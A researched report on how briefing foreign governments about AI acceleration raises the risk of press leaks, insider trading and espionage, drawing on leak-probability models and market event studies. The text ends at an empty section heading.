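# Leaks, market reactions and espionage when foreign governments are briefed on AI acceleration

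## AI acceleration and the decision to tell other governments

AI acceleration is faster AI progress caused by AI systems doing a growing share of AI research and development, the work of designing, training and testing new models. People did nearly all of that work for most of the field's history, but by 2026 the leading companies were handing whole tasks to agents, AI programs that plan and carry out a job over many steps. The extreme case is recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and develops its own successor with no human help. Anthropic, the US developer of the Claude models, wrote in its June 2026 report *When AI builds itself* that it had not reached that point, and that recursive self-improvement was not inevitable but could come sooner than most institutions are ready for.

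A government that learns of AI acceleration at a company on its territory has to decide whom to tell. It can keep the news to itself or give an ally or a rival a briefing, meaning a confidential official account. Developers can also brief foreign governments. A briefing may prevent a dangerous surprise, but it also enlarges the circle, which is everyone who knows the secret at a given time, including aides, interpreters and technical staff. Anyone in the circle can leak, which here means passing the secret without authorisation to the press, traders or a foreign intelligence service.

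### How far acceleration had gone by late 2026

Anthropic put a number on its own case in September 2026, with an index of how much of its research Claude performs. According to Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Claude led about 26% of the work in August, with people giving only high-level supervision. The comparable figure five months earlier was 1%, as GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* notes. (GovAI is a research organisation that studies AI governance, and the paper's many co-authors include OpenAI's chief scientist and an Anthropic co-founder.)

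In the 26% figure, "led" means level AL4 on a scale devised by the research group Epoch AI, which runs from AL0, no AI involvement, to AL5, where the AI works with no human at all. At AL4, the AI completes most of a task from a high-level prompt and a person only supervises. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese technology outlet's account of the index, describes the method. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from July's work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude then studied how the company carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude grader assigned the level. No measured work reached AL5, though more than 90% involved at least collaboration between people and AI. A weakness of the index is that it relies on Claude's judgement of Claude's own role, since Claude did both the studying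 and the grading.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a page dated 6 September, reported that the company had met its goal of building an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was running 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. A November sequel with the same main title, *Research acceleration* (2026), estimated that in October agents completed, unaided, 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Results varied widely by task. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reported that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for the systems that run models.

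Neither percentage measures speed. Under Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that Anthropic's June report cites, the parts of a process that have not sped up limit the pace of the whole. If AI handles a share *p* of the work *s* times faster than people did, and everything else goes on as before, the whole runs at 1/((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*) times its old speed. If *p* is 0.26 and the AI's part takes no time, the whole runs at 1/0.74, or about 1.35, times its old speed. This doesn't estimate Anthropic's real pace, because it ignores the help people get from AI on the other three-quarters of the work, but it shows that the share of tasks AI handles is only loosely related to the rate of progress. Anthropic had already met one such bottleneck, because Claude was producing code faster than people could review it.

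The best outside estimate of the pace comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. Its team spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October, reading internal data and interviewing about 15 employees, and concluded that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its previous pace. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change, and tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80% of it. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when models from other laboratories are included. Epoch AI's benchmarking showed no recent speed-up as of August, according to a report published that month by the Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank. METR's work deserves more weight because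 it is later and drew on internal records, but a range of 1.1 to 2.9 would still leave a foreign government unsure how much the pace had increased.

### What a government can learn that the public cannot

*When AI Builds AI*, published in January 2026 by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, said that the public evidence on automated AI research depended almost wholly on "patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies". Companies have released a good deal since then, but they still choose what to release, and OpenAI has said it will balance future disclosures against security and proprietary information.

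After its visit to Anthropic, METR published its headline conclusion without most of the evidence it had found most informative. The terms of access let Anthropic redact any non-public information. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed the evidence to keep out confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

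A government can get evidence of AI acceleration in several ways. Two US bills that IFP describes would create legal channels for it. The FRONTIER Act would have developers send the Department of Commerce periodic confidential reports summarising the catastrophic risks of using their models internally. The AI Incident Reporting Act would require a report when a model kept inside a company has shown, unprompted, that it can materially accelerate AI research. IFP also wants the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's AI testing body, to place staff inside the companies, and intelligence agencies to collect more on Chinese developers. Relying on intelligence can limit briefings, because a government may know things about acceleration abroad that it cannot share without exposing how it found out.

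An official who saw all the redacted material would not necessarily be certain what it meant. Much of it had several plausible readings, and both METR and Anthropic's researchers remained unsure how to interpret it as a whole. The official may therefore have only a judgement to pass on, and a foreign counterpart may mistake it for a fact.

### Why it might tell others

The case for telling other governments starts from the fear of a sudden lead. GovAI warns that automated research could compress years of progress into months and turn a modest advantage into a decisive one, and that even the prospect of such a lead could provoke international conflict. IFP puts the US lead over China at about eight months. By a crude calculation, if US developers doubled their pace for a year while Chinese developers kept to their old one, the lead would grow to about 20 months of progress at the old pace.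 The actual lead would probably be smaller because followers copy and catch up, but officials in Beijing would have to plan without knowing its size.

GovAI proposes that governments share information about incidents internationally, agree to pace progress if needed, and work in advance on tools for verifying such agreements. It also asks governments to clarify how deterrence would apply during an intelligence explosion, its term for the compressed scenario, so that nobody escalates by mistake. IFP is more cautious about slowing progress but recommends some of the same diplomacy. It wants Washington to use its AI dialogue with China to develop joint guidelines for managing rapid capability growth and to begin discussing which verification technologies each side would accept. It also recommends that countries with national AI institutes do similar work among themselves, partly because US and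 Chinese developers both run large amounts of computing in third countries.

Anthropic expects that it would slow or temporarily stop AI development if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. Such a pause would require several well-resourced laboratories in more than one country to stop under the same conditions, with agreement on what triggers the pause, what lifts it and who adjudicates. Governments probably could not agree on a trigger without telling one another something about how fast their own developers are progressing.

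Anthropic's report provides grounds for a serious objection to these proposals. Training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos, and whoever continues while others pause could take the lead. A rival government that receives an official account of acceleration might join a verification scheme, but it might equally conclude that it is falling behind and should race or steal the technology. The proposals assume that reliable information calms the government that receives it, which is plausible when that government would otherwise be guessing wildly, but much less so when the truth is alarming.

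IFP's report, Anthropic's report and GovAI's summary of its paper offer no guidance on leaks. IFP comes closest. It says that new transparency measures should consider what to disclose and to whom, and that some particularly sensitive information should go only to the US government. It also discusses espionage at length, but its concern is espionage against AI companies, and it does not address what happens once other governments hold the secret too.

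### What a briefing contains

A briefing on AI acceleration can disclose several kinds of information, some more secret than others. It may reveal that AI systems are speeding up AI development at a particular company or in a particular country. It may also include the evidence for this, such as measurements, the dates by which a developer expects to pass some threshold, and the names of people and unreleased models. Finally, it may disclose methods, such as training techniques, or even model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who obtains the weights can copy and run the model.

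Much of the information about AI acceleration is already public. OpenAI announced its progress on its website, and Kahn (2026) reported it in *Fortune*, in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, along with the chief scientist's call for the industry to slow down. Scripps News reported METR's finding of a doubled pace to general readers the day it came out, in *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). Chinese readers had Anthropic's 26% figure, with the scale and the sampling method, on the morning of 18 September, the date IT之家 gives for the figure's release.

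Anthropic has also told investors that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. The statement appears in its S-1, the document a company files with the US securities regulator before selling shares to the public. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), the threshold is met when overall capabilities advance, or are expected to advance, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and automation is a plausible cause. Cotra works at METR but took no part in its assessment and did not see the unredacted version. From the public text, she judged that Anthropic had already met the threshold.

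A briefing that disclosed only the fact of acceleration would mainly add reliable, official confirmation of what foreign governments had already heard as rumour or estimate. That confirmation is valuable because public estimates disagree and companies have commercial reasons to talk up their progress, so a foreign analyst who reads them all still has to guess how far to believe them. A government with inside access can reduce that uncertainty with a short statement.

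The evidence is less public, and it overlaps with the methods. To show that progress has doubled, a developer may have to reveal which experiments worked, and a competitor could use that. METR found it hard even to describe some of Anthropic's redactions without revealing what they covered. IFP is less concerned about disclosing general technical measures, which it thinks most leading US and Chinese developers already understand, than about disclosing specific breakthroughs that foreign companies have not matched.

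IFP calls model weights "the crown jewels" and judges that well-resourced state-backed groups can already steal them. A rival that stole a model capable of fully automated research could use it to train its own models. The proposals don't require one government to give weights to another, and a competent briefing would leave them out. But the briefing could still help a thief by revealing which model is worth stealing or the month it will be ready.

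Harm can follow from a briefing by four routes:

- **Press leak:** someone in the circle tells a journalist, and the government loses control of when and how the public and other capitals hear the news.
- **Trading:** someone in the circle, or a friend they tip off, buys or sells shares or bonds before the news is out.
- **Espionage:** a foreign service recruits a member of the circle or breaks into a briefed government's systems, and may take the secret without anyone noticing.
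- **Inference:** outsiders who have seen no part of the secret work it out from unusual official behaviour, such as a cancelled trip or a late-night meeting of ministers with technical advisers.

Only leaks to the press are sure to become public. Counting newspaper stories will therefore miss silent leaks, which reach a spy service or a trader but never become public.

The circle of people who know about AI acceleration is also large before any foreign official joins it. GovAI puts the number of people working on frontier AI research in the thousands, and in July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of the leading companies signed a public letter about the automation of their own work. Telling ten more people may hardly change the odds that the acceleration becomes known, but those ten may be most of the people outside the home government who have official confirmation of it or know a date. The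 evidence has to show how much each added government changes the risk for each kind of secret and each route to harm.

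## Models of how leak risk grows with the number of people told

The simplest model of a leak treats each person in the circle as a small, separate risk. Suppose each of *N* people leaks at a rate *h* per week, independently of the others and at the same rate every week. One person then keeps the secret for *t* weeks with probability exp(−*ht*). All *N* people keep it with that probability multiplied by itself *N* times, which is exp(−*hNt*). The chance that at least one of them leaks is the remainder:

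P = 1 − exp(−*hNt*)

No good measurement of *h* exists for briefings between governments, so the 0.1% per person per week used here is an assumption. If one government tells 60 of its people, the chance of a leak within two weeks is about 11%. If ten governments each tell 60, it is about 70%. The risk rises less than tenfold because some of the extra leaks would be of a secret that is already out.

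| Assumed *h*, per person per week | One government (60 people) | Ten governments (600 people) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1.2% | 11% |
| 0.1% | 11% | 70% |
| 1% | 70% | over 99.9% |

The estimate depends only on the product of *h*, *N* and *t*, so a tenfold error in *h* distorts it as much as a tenfold error in the headcount, *N*. People who disagree about whether ten governments can keep a secret may differ only in the value of *h* they assume.

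The Noisy Channel's blog post *The secret may be to keep fewer secrets* (2010) makes a similar calculation for companies. If each employee has about a 99.98% chance of keeping a given secret, the chance of a leak is 2% in a firm of 90 people and just under 20% in a firm of 900, and a firm of 20,000 leaks almost everything.

The formula also shows that the risk added by a briefing depends on how many people already know. If 1,300 employees of AI companies know about an acceleration and leak at the assumed rate, the chance of a leak within two weeks is already about 93%. Briefing 60 people in a foreign government adds less than one percentage point. But this calculation treats all leaks as equal, and official confirmation matters more than an engineer's remark.

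### A rate drawn from exposed conspiracies

The best-known attempt to estimate a leak rate from real cases comes from Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, who wanted to know whether something like a faked Moon landing could have stayed secret. His formula for the chance of exposure within *t* years is

L = 1 − exp(−*tφ*), where *φ* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

Here *p* is the chance that one person exposes the secret in a year, and *φ* is the chance that at least one of *N* people does. Grimes estimated *p* from three scandals. The first was PRISM, the US National Security Agency (NSA) internet surveillance programme that Edward Snowden revealed in 2013. The second was the Tuskegee experiment, in which US health officials observed Black men with syphilis and withheld penicillin from them. The third was the FBI laboratory's use of unsound forensic methods. Grimes assumed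 that each secret had at least an even chance of exposure by the time it came out, and calculated *p* from that.

| Case | People counted | Years to exposure | Estimated *p*, per person per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 30,000 | 6 | 4.09 in a million |
| Tuskegee | 6,700 | 25 | 4.20 in a million |
| FBI forensics | 500 | 6 | 245 in a million |

Grimes used the lowest rate for his predictions, to give the conspirators the benefit of the doubt. At that rate, the risk of a leak during a two-week briefing is about 1 in 100,000 for 60 people and 1 in 10,000 for 600. Even the FBI rate, his highest, gives about 0.5% for 600 people, compared with 70% in the basic model. The basic model's assumed *h* of 0.1% a week is more than 10,000 times his lowest rate and about 200 times the FBI rate.

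The formula also never gives a leak risk above about 3.8% for two weeks, even if a million people know the secret and each is bound to leak it within the year. The derivation in *Can You Keep a Secret?* (Ross, 2022) shows why. The exponent should contain the expected number of leaks per year, which can be any size, but Grimes inserts the probability of a leak in a year, which can't exceed 1. The two are nearly equal for small groups of reliable people, but not for large or careless groups.

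Readers found a different error within days of publication. Grimes had also modelled circles that shrink as members die, and his curves for these showed the chance of exposure rising and then falling. A commenter, nmrqip (2016), pointed out in *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section* that a cumulative chance cannot fall. Grimes's *Correction* (2016) replaced *tφ* with the sum of *φ* over time, after which every curve rises. His results for circles of constant size still held. The correction matters for briefings because the number of people told grows, and the right exponent for a growing circle adds up how long each person has known.

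The numbers drew more serious criticism than the algebra. In the same comment thread, Martin Robbins objected that nobody could derive a general rate from three cases when one gave a figure over 50 times larger than the other two. The paper's handling editor replied that three estimates were better than none.

*Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?* (Hagen, 2022) is the fullest critique. Grimes sampled only conspiracies that came to light, which probably makes *p* too high. He also assumed that everyone at an institution knew the secret, which makes *p* too low. If only 300 of the NSA's 30,000 staff knew about PRISM, for example, the rate per person is about 100 times larger. Grimes acknowledged both problems. He also counted the Tuskegee secret only from when penicillin became available, but Hagen thinks it lasted 40 years, because the doctors deceived their subjects from the start in 1932.

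Hagen's distinction between a leak and an exposure is his point most relevant to briefings. In 2006 a technician at AT&T alleged that the company was giving the NSA access to vast amounts of data, and two NSA employees, Thomas Drake and Bill Binney, also revealed relevant information. Little happened until Snowden produced documents. Grimes's rate therefore measures how often someone exposes a secret convincingly enough to end the secrecy. A trader or a spy service can benefit from a much weaker leak, including one that newspapers ignore.

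There are other reasons not to apply the rate to a political briefing. All three secrets lasted at least six years, so the sample includes none that leaked within two weeks. Grimes calls the model "memoryless" in his follow-up, *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* (2021), meaning that a leak is as likely on a given day in the tenth year as on the first day. But news of AI acceleration would be most valuable to a journalist or trader when it was fresh. Many of those who kept the secrets in Grimes's sample were career staff with little to gain by talking, whereas a political briefing goes to people who deal with reporters every week.

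Evidence about such people suggests a much higher rate. *The Leaky Leviathan* (Pozen 2013), a study of how the US government treats leaks, cites a mid-1980s survey in which 42% of current and former senior officials said they had at least once thought it appropriate to leak to the press. The survey's designers took this as an admission of leaking and thought the true figure was higher. If these officials served an average of five years, which is a guess, 42% implies about 0.2% per person per week. But that rate covers everything they knew, and the survey didn't ask specifically about classified information. A rate of 0.1% a week therefore looks high for one ordinary secret, though it is easier to believe for the biggest story an official knows.

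### Careless talk between insiders

In the basic model, the risk of a leak grows in proportion to the number of people told, as long as the risk is small. The risk may grow faster for some leaks. In one model in *Models for Managing Secrets* (Steele, 1989), the likelihood of disclosure rises with the square of the number of people who know.

Arvin Quist offered a possible explanation for this in an appendix to an Oak Ridge study of US classification from the early 1990s, *Classification Duration Based on the Probability of Unauthorized Disclosure*. He argued that deliberate betrayal is proportional to headcount. From publicly reported cases, he estimated about one spy per 100,000 people with security clearances, or between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 if every Washington leak counted as deliberate disclosure. He warned that his figures might be accurate only to within a factor of ten.

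The risk from careless talk grows with the number of pairs of insiders, because it takes two of them to have a conversation that a stranger overhears. *N* people form *N*(*N* − 1)/2 pairs, so telling ten times as many people creates about 100 times as many pairs. Quist thought this growth would slow in large projects, where nobody meets more than a few hundred colleagues.

How far this applies to foreign briefings depends on whether the briefed governments talk to one another. Sixty people in one government form 1,770 pairs. Ten such governments that never discuss the matter with one another form 17,700 pairs, ten times as many. If all 600 people can talk freely, they form 179,700 pairs, roughly a hundred times as many as in one government. On this reasoning, a joint summit with shared working groups is riskier than ten separate briefings to the same people. The difference may be modest in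 practice, since most officials would still talk mainly to colleagues in their own capital.

### Governments that are already penetrated

Independence is the weakest assumption in the basic model. If a foreign service already reads a prime minister's messages, the secret is lost as soon as it arrives, and it hardly matters whether the prime minister tells five people or 50. Past penetrations of allied services make this a practical concern. The unit of risk is then the government, and the formula for *G* governments, each with a chance *q* of being penetrated where it counts, is

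P = 1 − (1 − *q*)^*G*

If *q* is 10%, which is again an assumption, the risk of at least one silent leak is 10% with one government and 65% with ten, however few people each government tells. With ten governments, the risk is 18% if *q* is 2% and 97% if *q* is 30%.

These figures assume that the penetrations are independent. If all ten governments relied on the same communications system, a single compromise would expose them all, and the risk would be nearer 10% than 65%. A government can reduce *q* by giving the briefing in person and leaving no documents, though this helps little if a spy attends the briefing.

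Combining the two models allows the precautions to be compared. If ten governments are briefed, with 60 people in each, *h* at 0.1% a week and *q* at 10%, the chance of at least one leak within two weeks is about 90%. Cutting the number of people in each government to five lowers that chance to 68%, while keeping 60 people in each but briefing only three governments lowers it to 49%. If penetration is anywhere near this common, the number of governments matters more than the number of officials in each.

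### Aides and the order of briefings

A leader briefed on AI acceleration will rarely be the only person in their government to hear of it, because they will need technical staff to judge whether to believe it and ministers, who have their own advisers, to decide what to do. If the leader tells seven people and each of them tells seven more, 57 people know. If everyone tells three instead, 13 know. Under the basic model, with *h* at 0.1%, the risk of a leak within two weeks is about 11% with 57 people and 2.6% with 13. Ross concludes that the argument from numbers cannot rule out a small conspiracy that never needs new members. That exception does not cover a briefing meant to prompt action, because acting on it requires telling more people.

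Timing matters because the exponent is the sum of each person's leak rate multiplied by how long they have known. Suppose a government plans to make an announcement in four weeks and wants to brief two others first. One would share the secret with 20 people who each leak at a rate of 0.05% a week, and the other with 60 people who each leak at 0.3% a week. Briefing the safer government now and the riskier one a week before the announcement gives a 20% chance of an early leak. Reversing the order raises the chance to 52%, although the same 80 people are told.

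The order of briefing also changes how much risk the next recipient adds. The safer government adds about 4 percentage points if it is the only one told for the whole four weeks. It adds about 2 if the riskier government already knows, because the secret may well leak anyway. The riskier government should therefore be told as late as the purpose of the briefing allows, and once it knows, there is less reason to delay telling safer governments.

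Briefing governments later protects less against espionage than against leaks. If a rival has penetrated a government, it gets the secret the day that government is briefed, however late the briefing is. A delay still leaves the rival less time to use what it steals.

### Blame and deliberate leaks

So far *h* has been a fixed number, but people respond to the chance of getting caught, which falls as more people are told. An investigator with no other clues starts with 60 suspects in one government and 600 in ten. Quist cites an official's account that when agencies asked the US Justice Department to look into a leak, the department often began by asking how many people had access, and probably wouldn't investigate if the answer was several hundred. According to The Noisy Channel, people in larger organisations also have less stake in the organisation's success, which is another reason for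 *h* to rise with *N*. If *h* rose only with the square root of the headcount, the 70% risk for ten governments would become 98%.

A larger group makes a leaker harder to identify, but only up to a limit. *Cryptogenography* (2014), a paper in theoretical computer science, studies a game in which a group reveals a one-bit secret while an eavesdropper tries to identify which member originally held it. Two players can make the eavesdropper guess wrong a third of the time, and no method does better than three-eighths. Larger groups can raise this above 56%, but no group can reach 75%. Officials under investigation may not cooperate to hide the source as the players do, so real leakers could be easier to find.

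Pozen thinks investigators could catch many more leakers than they do. Between 2005 and 2009 the FBI opened 26 investigations into leaks that US intelligence agencies had referred to it, and identified suspects in 14. Pozen notes that the FBI may have chosen the easier cases. Still, a story that describes one meeting often narrows the suspects to those who attended. Narrowing the list would help less with a foreign briefing, because the government that supplied the secret can't question another government's ministers or search their phones.

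Pozen argues more broadly that governments tolerate leaks because they use them. He uses "plant" for an anonymous disclosure directed by the president or close advisers, and coins "pleak" for the many disclosures that fall between full authorisation and none. A plant lets a government test a policy or warn an adversary without making an official statement. It works only if readers can't be sure who is behind it, and a steady flow of unauthorised leaks keeps them unsure. By Pozen's count, the United States brought only about a dozen criminal cases over leaks to the media in the 96 years after it passed the Espionage Act in 1917. Sagar (2013) disputes this explanation, arguing that legal, technological and political constraints have left the executive branch unable to stop leaks.

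The two disagree about motive, but on either account few leakers face prosecution, so a government deciding whom to brief can leave that disagreement unsettled. It does need to know which officials are most likely to leak. According to the journalists and insiders Pozen cites, senior officials leak far more often than career staff, who have fewer contacts in the press and more to lose. Henry Cabot Lodge Jr., as US ambassador to Vietnam, called leaking "one of my weapons for doing this job." Telling only ministers therefore keeps *N* small but selects people with a high *h*.

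A plant authorised by one government can be a leak of another government's secret. A foreign leader told in confidence about AI acceleration might authorise an aide to brief a newspaper, to build support for new spending or to embarrass a rival. Such leaks aren't independent either, because one contested proposal, such as a pause in AI development, could give officials in several capitals a reason to talk in the same week.

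### When leaving people out is riskier

Telling more people could prevent some leaks. Officials who see colleagues going to unexplained meetings will speculate, and they have no obligation to protect a secret nobody trusted them with. Those who feel slighted may complain in public, as finance ministers left out of briefings on powerful AI models did in 2026. Neither Grimes nor Quist accounts for this, since both count only leaks that begin with people who know the secret.

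The argument can be tested by giving excluded officials a rate of their own. Let *s* be the weekly chance that one of them sets off a damaging story by guessing or complaining. Admitting that official removes *s* but adds *h* for the official and *h* for each of the *a* aides who will then need to know. Telling the official lowers the risk only if

*s* > (1 + *a*)*h*

If each minister has five aides and *h* is 0.1%, the break-even point is a 0.6% chance per week that a minister who is left out sets off a story. Suppose ten ministers have noticed that something is going on. If that chance is 1% for each of them, the risk over two weeks is 18% if they are left out and 11% if they and their aides are told. If it is 0.3%, leaving them out is safer, with a risk of 6%.

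This result depends mostly on the aides. A minister who agrees to hear the secret without aides is worth telling whenever *s* exceeds *h*, which is plausible for someone already suspicious and annoyed. But a guess does less harm than a leak from someone who knows, so the case for inclusion is weaker than these figures suggest. If an informed leak is twice as damaging as a guess, the break-even point doubles to 1.2% a week.

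Inclusion also works only on people who have noticed something, since an official who suspects nothing has an *s* of zero. It does not protect against espionage either. Briefing a resentful foreign government may stop its ministers from speculating to reporters, but if a rival intelligence service has already penetrated that government, the briefing gives that service official confirmation of what had been gossip.

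## Trading records as evidence of leaked official secrets

An unreported leak can still leave a trace in market prices if it reaches a trader. To profit from the secret, the trader has to buy or sell something, and large enough orders move the price. Researchers can look for that movement years later, once they know when the information was secret.

Researchers usually use an event study, which measures how far prices moved around a dated piece of news, beyond what the wider market explains. The unexplained part is called the abnormal return. To look for leaks, researchers check whether prices were already moving in the direction the news would push them before it came out. A single early movement does not prove a leak, because a price moving at random will go the right way about half the time. The test needs many announcements, and it works best when everyone knows the release time in advance,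 as with official economic statistics.

### The end of early access to British statistics

Until 2017, British ministers, their advisers and other officials could see market-sensitive economic figures about 24 hours before the public, partly so that ministers could prepare their comments. The official code of practice called for a strict limit on the number of people with access, but that number grew. Kurov, Sancetta and Wolfe (2022), in *Drift Begone! Release Policies and Preannouncement Informed Trading*, used a freedom of information request to find out how many people had early access to gross domestic product (GDP) figures. The number was 10 or 11 from 2006 to 2009, 39 in 2011, and around 50 from 2015 to 2017. For some statistics it was over 100.

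The Office for National Statistics (ONS) ended early access to its statistics on 1 July 2017, and the Bank of England followed on 24 July, with exceptions for a few people who needed the figures to make a decision in the public interest. This is the closest thing to an experiment on how the number of people with early access affects leaks, because the same statistics kept coming out but most officials no longer saw them the day before. Selected reporters could still read some of the figures early in locked briefing rooms, so the change mainly affected officials.

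PublicTechnology's *Government under pressure to restrict pre-release access to statistics* describes a Wall Street Journal analysis of 207 British releases between April 2011 and December 2016. In 172 of them the figure differed from analysts' consensus, and in 59.7% of those cases the market had moved beforehand in a way that anticipated the result. If the direction of each move were as random as a coin toss, a percentage that high would occur less than 1% of the time.

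Kurov and colleagues ran a finer test on the price of pound-dollar futures from January 2012 to December 2019. They chose ten regular British announcements. The ONS published five and the Bank of England one. Private bodies published the other four, which nobody received early through the official system. For each release they calculated the surprise:

S = (A − E)/σ

Here A is the published figure, E is the median forecast of professional forecasters, and σ is a standard deviation that puts all ten announcements on the same scale. They then estimated how far the pound moved per unit of surprise in each five-minute interval from 90 minutes before the release to five minutes after it. The drift is the sum of the movements before the release, and dividing it by the total movement gives the share of the news that was already in the price before the release.

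Six of the ten announcements moved the pound. Four were ONS figures, for retail sales, consumer prices, industrial production and GDP, and two were private surveys of purchasing managers. Before July 2017, a typical surprise in retail sales moved the pound by about 0.22%, and about 0.10 percentage points of that move came before the release. The share that came before the release was 50% for consumer prices and 30% for industrial production, and it averaged 42% across the three. The pound showed no significant drift before the GDP figures or the private surveys.

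After early access ended, the drift in the four official series fell by about 94%, and the remainder was statistically indistinguishable from zero. The pound's reaction at the moment of release grew by 32% and took a few seconds longer to settle, as the news was no longer reaching the market early.

A general shift in the currency market doesn't explain this well. Over the same period, the pound's reaction to the official British figures on release grew, while its reaction to the private surveys shrank and its average reaction to US economic announcements fell by about 60%. Kurov and colleagues found that the 2016 Brexit referendum had no significant effect on the drift, and they got similar results when they ended the sample at three earlier dates. But they had only about 30 releases of each statistic after the change, so they had to pool the four official series.

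The design also has a weakness that these checks don't address. Anyone trading on leaked figures might have stopped for fear of getting caught, because the newspaper analysis and the campaign against early access put pressure on them. The research also had some connection to the reform. Sancetta's university told REF, the national exercise that grades British university research, that his earlier work had prompted the journalism and led to the change in policy. That doesn't undermine the price data, but it is a reason to want others to replicate the work.

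### Leaks or good forecasting

The earlier study, *Price Drift Before U.S. Macroeconomic News* (2018), by the same three economists and Georg Strasser, examined futures on share indices and US government bonds around 30 kinds of US announcement. Twenty of these moved markets, and prices drifted substantially before nine of the 20. The drift began about 30 minutes before the release and accounted for about 40% of the total price movement, much as in Britain.

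Drift of this kind can arise without a leak. Some traders may forecast better than the professionals whose median estimate is used to measure the surprise. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *What Drives Informed Trading Before Public Releases?* (2016) describes a predictor built only from information that was public before the announcement. The predictor was related to the early price movements, which suggests that careful analysis of public data can give traders an advantage. Other traders buy private data, such as satellite images, as a proxy for the official figures.

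The US study favoured leaks as the explanation because statistics with less secure release procedures showed more drift, but those statistics may also differ from the others in unmeasured ways. The British evidence is stronger because it compares the same statistics before and after the change in July 2017. Forecasting skill and satellite images would have been as useful after that date as before it, so they would not explain a difference between the two periods. Even so, Kurov and colleagues call their results only "suggestive" of leakage.

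If leaks caused all the drift, the average early share of 42% implies that traders had leaked information about at least 42% of releases. A release that nobody leaked should show no drift on average, and a leaked one should show no more than the full price movement unless traders overshoot. If 100 people saw each figure for a day, the basic model of leak risk gives a leak rate of about 3.8% per person per week, nearly 40 times the 0.1% assumed earlier for a briefing.

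That comparison is too pessimistic for most secrets. An economic statistic is unusually easy to sell, because it comes out every month at a known time and its effect on prices is predictable. The model also attributes the leaks equally to 100 people, when one official with a regular buyer could have produced the whole effect.

The evidence that risk rises with the number of people given early access is weaker than the 94% fall suggests. The reform cut early access from dozens of people to almost none, so it shows the effect of nearly ending access but not whether 50 people are riskier than ten. GDP is the only statistic for which Kurov and colleagues could trace the whole access list, and it showed no significant drift even though the list had grown about fivefold. Studies of a ten-month period in 1999 and 2000 found no early movement in the pound. That would fit a risk that grew with the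 lists, but much else about currency trading changed in between.

### Share prices and secret coups

Economic statistics are secret for a day or so, and many officials routinely handle them. Plans to overthrow a government are closer to the secrets in a political briefing. In *Coups, Corporations, and Classified Information*, Dube, Kaplan and Naidu (2011) tested whether such plans reached the stock market during the Cold War.

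The study covered five countries where the CIA had tried to change the regime, the planning documents had since become public, and the targeted government had seized property from a company with listed shares. The declassified timelines contained 22 secret decisions that met the study's criteria. Most authorised or funded an operation, and the rest scaled one back or cancelled it. A decision generally had to come from a head of government, a minister or the head of an intelligence agency, or commit at least $1 million. The study also counted the secret killing of the Congolese leader Patrice Lumumba, which took about a month to become public.

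A successful coup would probably return the seized property, so a secret authorisation should raise the company's value if traders hear of it. Dube and colleagues measured each company's exposure as the value of its seized assets divided by its market value. They estimated the abnormal return over the four days beginning with each decision, scaled up to a hypothetical company whose assets had all been seized.

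| Target | Companies | Secret decisions | Four-day abnormal return for a fully exposed company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iran, 1953 | Anglo-Iranian Oil | 3 | 7.4% |
| Guatemala, 1952–54 | United Fruit | 4 | 16.5% |
| Congo, 1960–61 | Union Minière | 5 | 22.7% |
| Chile, 1970–73 | Anaconda, Kennecott, ITT and three others | 4 | 1.7% (not significant) |
| Cuba, 1960–62 | United Fruit, Coca-Cola and nine others | 6 | −1.4% (not significant) |

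For a company that had lost everything, the average share price gain across the five countries was 9.4% over four days (standard error 2.7 percentage points) and 13.4% over 16 days. The real companies had lost much less, with an average exposure of 17.9%, so their shares gained about 1.6% in four days. Even so, the authorisations added about three times as much to share prices as the coups themselves did.

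Twenty-two decisions make a small sample, so Dube and colleagues ran several tests to rule out coincidence. When they dropped every day on which the *New York Times* had mentioned both the country and its leader, the estimate rose to 12.5%. Similar companies in the same industries showed no significant effect. When they moved all the dates forwards or backwards by five to 40 days, none of the false dates produced a significant return. When they compared the price movements with those from a quieter period before the nationalisations, 13 of the 22 were in the top fifth, which would happen by chance less than once in 5,000 tries.

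The cancelled operations are the most persuasive evidence of leaks. Secret decisions about operations that never went ahead also moved share prices, and shares in a fully exposed company fell by 11.7% within four days of a secret decision to call one off. Governments may have authorised coups when conditions already favoured the companies, and investors may have been responding to those conditions, but it is hard to see what public news would have produced both patterns.

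The traders' identities are unknown. Officials and companies had close ties. Allen Dulles, the CIA director for most of these operations, had sat on United Fruit's board, and a former CIA director was on ITT's. The Iranian coup also involved two governments. The CIA and its British counterpart, MI6, approved it on 19 June 1953, Winston Churchill on 1 July and Dwight Eisenhower on 11 July. The British state owned most of the company whose shares rose. Any of several circles in London and Washington could have been the source, and the price data do not show which.

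Dube and colleagues offer two explanations for the lack of an effect in Cuba. Traders may have expected the operations to fail, or so many of them may already have suspected the plans that another secret approval added no new information. If the second explanation is right, news of AI acceleration may be less valuable to a trader than a well-kept secret, since so much of it is already public. A date or the name of an unreleased model could still be valuable.

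### Working out a secret without a leaker

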